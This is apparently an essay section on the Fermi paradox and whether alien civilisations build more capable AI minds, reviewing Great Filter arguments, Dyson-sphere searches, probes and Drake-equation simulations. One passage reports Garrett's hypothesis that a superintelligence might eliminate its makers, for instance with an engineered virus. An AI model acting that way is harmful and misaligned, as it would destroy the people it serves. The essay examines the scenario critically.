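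This is the best argument from the human example, but it has two weaknesses. First, if civilisations typically die within 200 years of inventing radio, all those that manage to build more capable minds will have done so quickly, so our speed is little evidence that most civilisations get that far. Second, if half of civilisations build such minds as soon as they can and the other half never do, the builders will all look like us even though the stage is not near-universal.

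### The Great Filter

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the lack of visible aliens is evidence about the whole path from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads across space. At least one step on that path must be very unlikely, and he called the obstacle the Great Filter. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, lists his nine steps:

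1. a suitable star system
2. molecules that reproduce
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. organisms with many cells
7. intelligent animals that use tools
8. a civilisation like ours
9. an explosion of colonisation

Building more capable minds isn't on the list, but would probably come between the last two steps.

As a rough statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/*n*. If a billion planets in our galaxy have had a fair chance and none has produced a visible expansion, the chance for each planet is probably less than three in a billion. That chance combines the probabilities of all the steps leading to expansion, so we can't tell from it which step is hard. If we found that life had begun independently on Mars, the early steps would look easier, and the obstacle would more likely come later, perhaps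 in our own future.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) places the great filter at the development of AI. He expects rival groups to turn AI into a weapon, which could start a nuclear war before the machines are superintelligent. If a civilisation survives that, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and get rid of them, for instance with an engineered virus. People spread over several planets would be harder to wipe out, but AI is advancing much faster than space travel. Garrett therefore estimates that a communicating civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years. With his optimistic figures for the rest of the Drake equation, that leaves one or two in the galaxy at any time, few enough for radio searches to have missed.

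Garrett says at the start that he assumes other civilisations develop AI and then superintelligence, so his paper can't be evidence that they do. The lack of detected signals is also consistent with values of *L* other than his estimate. A lifetime of 10,000 years would give about 100 civilisations among the galaxy's more than 100 billion stars, and a large radio search that reported in 2020 covered only 1,327 nearby stars. Lifetimes could even be enormous if the biological steps are much harder than he assumes. If the chances of life, intelligence and technology multiplied to one in a billion instead of one in ten, the galaxy would have no civilisations most of the time, even if each one lasted a billion years.

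His two disasters also differ in whether they support the claim that building more capable minds is near-universal. A civilisation destroyed by its own superintelligence supports it, because it has built a more capable mind, but one that dies in a war fought with weaker AI didn't last long enough to count.

### Why wouldn't we see the machines?

The usual objection to Garrett is that a catastrophe that killed the makers would leave their machines. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) argues that a machine culture's activities should also become apparent in searches for alien technology. Garrett accepts that machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy, but he answers that the catastrophe may destroy them too.

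If technological civilisations are common, whatever explains the lack of visible alien machines must apply to almost every one of them. Garrett's optimistic figures imply that a new technological civilisation arises in the galaxy about once a century, which makes ten million in the past billion years. If just one in a million left machines that spread through the galaxy, we would expect ten such cases, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 22,000.

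Hanson and colleagues (2021) modelled expanding civilisations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "loud" if it spreads fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the space it occupies, and "quiet" if it doesn't do all three. In the model, loud civilisations appear at random places, spread at a constant speed and prevent anyone else from evolving in the space they take. The model doesn't depend on whether the settlers are machines or animals.

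The group wanted to explain why humans have appeared so early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life ought to come long after us unless something stops it. Loud civilisations would stop it by filling the universe, leaving no empty regions where others could evolve. This is another selection effect, because a species can only evolve where machines have not already taken over, so it will find its neighbourhood empty. The emptiness of our galaxy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

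Fast expansion also makes loud civilisations hard to see coming. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if one starts *d* light years away and spreads at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the time between its light arriving and its machines arriving is

$$d\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right) \text{ years}$$

If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded towards us at half the speed of light, it would arrive a billion years after we could first see it. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap would be only about 10 million years, and most observers who could see the civilisation would already be inside it. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, although we can't see any of them.

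In their model, machine successors can be common among civilisations only if civilisations are rare. They calculate that if more than about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 turns loud, we shouldn't expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. Suppose 95% of civilisations build more capable minds and 1% of those produce a loud expansion. Almost one in a hundred civilisations then turns loud, and there would have been only about one civilisation for every hundred galaxies.

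### Looking for waste heat

Machines that expand need energy, and nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that surround a star with solar collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. The collectors would absorb starlight and give off infrared radiation. A civilisation that did this throughout its galaxy would make the galaxy dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

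Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this in about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. They used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. None of the galaxies turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty were bright enough in the mid-infrared to be consistent with turning more than 50%, but dust can also make a galaxy that bright. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a well-known galaxy full of dust and young stars.

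A newer analysis, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026), sets much tighter limits on how much waste heat alien technology could be producing in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. For waste heat at about room temperature, no more than one galaxy in 6,200 could be converting starlight equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's output. The limit for a typical galaxy in the sample was under 2%, but that is still about 540 million times the Sun's output, so half a billion Sun-like stars could be completely enclosed in one galaxy without being detected.

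These limits apply to a product of several unknown shares. Let *g* be the share of galaxies that produced a technological civilisation long enough ago, and *e* the share of more capable minds that go on to use a fifth of their galaxy's light. With one civilisation per galaxy, the search shows that

$$g \times p \times e < \frac{1}{6{,}200}$$

If *p* is 95% and *e* is 10%, at most about 0.17% of galaxies have had such a civilisation. If *p* is 1% and *e* is still 10%, the share could be as high as 16%. The survey fits both cases equally well, so we can't use it to estimate *p* without independent estimates of *e* and the share of galaxies that have had such a civilisation.

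### Seven strange stars

Searches within our own galaxy can detect much smaller projects. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) compared the visible and infrared brightness of about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years with 220,745 models of stars that had partial Dyson spheres. About 11,000 stars fitted a model reasonably well. The group then removed stars in dusty nebulae, stars with poor data, and stars that had blurred together with another object in the images. Seven remained, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, cool and red.

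Other astronomers soon suspected that the extra infrared came from distant galaxies behind the stars. At its longest wavelengths, WISE blurs together objects less than about 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared came from exactly the same place as the visible light. They found clear contamination for stars B and C, and suggestive evidence of it for A. Astronomers using radio telescopes had already found an active galaxy close to G. D, E and F still showed no obvious sign of contamination.

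Much sharper images from the James Webb Space Telescope then explained two of those three. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from D and another about as close to E. A Dyson sphere around either star would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have appeared as a single point. The galaxies account for the extra infrared, and the stars look ordinary. Of the original seven candidates, only F has no known sign of another source for its extra infrared. Later work on the project has added three candidates, at least one of which also lacks an obvious explanation.

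We should expect such coincidences among five million stars. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate, from the original group's estimate of how densely these galaxies cover the sky, that about 60 of the stars would have one within 3.25 arcseconds. Other checks would catch many of these cases.

The search could have missed most kinds of machine civilisation. It covered at most one in 20,000 of the galaxy's stars, and only structures that absorb at least 10% of a star's light and have temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin (about −170 to 430°C). For a star like the Sun, 10% is almost two trillion times the power humanity uses. A machine could be far more capable than any person, and use a million times humanity's power, while staying far below that threshold. These searches are therefore very poor tests of whether civilisations build more capable minds, though they are good tests of whether civilisations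 build on an enormous scale.

### Common but invisible?

Someone who believes that machine minds are common has several ways to explain why nobody has seen them. In his 2025 paper, Garrett argues that they are detectable only briefly. He assumes that a technology becomes visible across space at some level of capability and becomes obsolete, or unrecognisable to us, once it is a million times better. A million is about 20 doublings, so

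$$\text{detection window} \approx 20 \times \text{doubling time}$$

A machine civilisation whose technology doubles in capability every 100 years would be visible for about 2,000 years. That falls to 500 years if the doubling time is 25 years, 100 years if it is five, and only 20 years if it is one. Searches would therefore tend to find civilisations that progress slowly.

This works well for radio. Within fifty years, people have replaced many of their powerful broadcasts with weak, scattered digital signals that are harder to detect from far away. It works less well for heat, because no advance in technology eliminates it. If energy use doubled as well, 44 doublings would take humanity from its present consumption to the entire output of the Sun, making the civilisation easier to see. The argument holds only if machines keep getting more capable without using much more power. That is possible,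 since a brain runs on 20 watts, but Garrett's formula gives no reason to expect it.

Machines might also expand quietly. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines small probes that carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material to other stars as insurance. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours at perfect efficiency, which a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. They would need hardly any communication, and no empire or Dyson spheres.

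Ivliev thinks that because probes take so few resources, at least some civilisations would send them, and some should have reached the Solar System if an old civilisation had ever arisen within range. He infers that no such civilisation arose, rather than that quiet machines are common. In his view, the missing step is an industry that can repair and extend itself away from its home planet. This requires more than a mind more capable than its makers, so civilisations could regularly build such minds and still fail before they develop that industry.

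We might not have noticed alien probes in the solar system. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks it would be hard to tell an asteroid mined by machines from one shaped by nature. He considers the Moon a better place to look, because a probe could build nuclear reactors there from local materials, and those reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Nobody has searched the Moon thoroughly for such traces, so the lack of known artefacts is still weak evidence that there are none.

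In his transcension hypothesis, the futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilisations move towards ever denser and more efficient computing and lose interest in spreading out. A fast mind would have some reason to do this, because a signal takes just over four years to reach the nearest star. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting more than four million years. The astronomer Sergei Popov similarly suggests that AI would talk a civilisation out of expanding for prestige or romance.

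Ivliev replies that a civilisation could keep nearly all its computing at home and still send a few backups. If a local disaster has probability *q* and would cause a loss *V*, probes that would prevent the loss are worth sending if they cost less than *q* × *V*. That cost could be tiny. Smart's idea is plausible for many civilisations, but a few exceptions would be enough to fill a galaxy with probes.

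### Tools, or nobody there

Dougan draws the opposite conclusion from the silence. He argues that falling birth rates will eventually end humanity and probably other intelligent species. The world average fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and he projects a population of about 10 million by 2550. Machines could carry on without us, so he asks why machines from older civilisations haven't colonised the galaxy. He answers that "machines will not become conscious" and will remain tools that stop working when their owners die out.

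Even if his population forecast is right, it leaves over five hundred years to build a more capable mind. The argument about machines also rests on confusing consciousness with ability. A machine that felt nothing could still run mines, build rockets and copy itself, and the definition of a more capable mind doesn't require consciousness.

His inference also depends on there having been other civilisations. Suppose we start with even odds that machines everywhere remain tools or that they take over and visibly expand, and a 30% chance that no other civilisation has arisen in the galaxy. Silence is certain if machines remain tools and 30% likely if they take over, so observing it raises the probability that they remain tools from 50% to 77%. If the chance that we are alone is 90%, the probability rises only to 53%.

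Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that we may well be alone. Most people who use the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy multiply one best guess for each factor. But if experts' estimates of how often life begins differ by many powers of ten, we should multiply ranges of values instead. The average number of other civilisations can then be large even though it is quite likely that there are none. For example, if the galaxy has a 50% chance of containing 1,000 other civilisations and a 50% chance of containing none, the average is 500. When the three combined estimates from the published literature, about 30% of the combinations gave no other civilisations in the Milky Way.

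| Explanation of the silence | What it implies about *p* | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys its makers | Could be high | The machines almost always die too |
| Short detection window | Could be high | Machines almost never use energy on a vast scale |
| Quiet expansion | Could be high | Nobody has noticed the probes, or none came this way |
| Inward development | Could be high | Almost no machines send out probes |
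| Machines remain tools | Nothing definite, since a tool could be more capable than its makers | Machines never act for long without their makers |
| Civilisations are rare | Nothing | At least one earlier step is very unlikely |

Rarity seems the best of these explanations, because it doesn't need every civilisation, or every machine, to behave in the same way. It is also the least helpful for estimating *p*. If civilisations are rare, we would expect to see no alien machines whether 1% or 99% of civilisations build more capable minds.

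### A simulation in which machines dominate

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran simulations to test whether alien intelligence is mostly artificial. He used two versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for artificial ones. A computer picked random values for every factor, calculated how many of each kind the Milky Way would contain, and repeated this 100,000 times. He found AI more likely to dominate than biology in every case he tried.

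| Median lifetimes | Median number of biological civilisations | Median number of artificial ones | Biology dominates | AI dominates | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology 1,000 years, AI 1 million | 0.5 | 0.7 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Both 1 million years | 68 | 0.7 | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| Biology 1,000 years, AI 100 million | 0.5 | 103 | 3% | 75% | 22% |

In the middle row, the median number of biological civilisations is about a hundred times the number of artificial ones, yet AI dominates more often. This is because De Visscher counts AI as dominant in any galaxy that contains it, however many biological civilisations are there. He reasons that machines would spread much faster. This is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding, though it may well be true.

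If the rule were reversed, so that biology won wherever it was present, biology would dominate in about 46% of runs and AI in about 18%, judging by the medians in the top row. The rule matters even more for the observable universe as a whole, where biology and AI almost always both exist and AI dominates in 99.5% of runs under the original rule.

Lifetimes are the other important input. Giving AI a median lifetime of 100 million years raises its share from 48% to 75%, because a few long-lived machine civilisations can account for most civilisation-years. How often the galaxy is empty depends heavily on how easily life begins. When De Visscher made life much less likely to begin, about 95% of his modelled galaxies had no civilisations.

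The input closest to *p* is the share of communicating species that go on to build AI. De Visscher treats this step as being as difficult as learning to communicate between the stars, so he lets the share vary from 1% to 100%, with a median of 10%. It exceeds 95% in only about one run in ninety. In his simulation, machines dominate about half of all galaxies even though, in most runs, the great majority of communicating species never build them.
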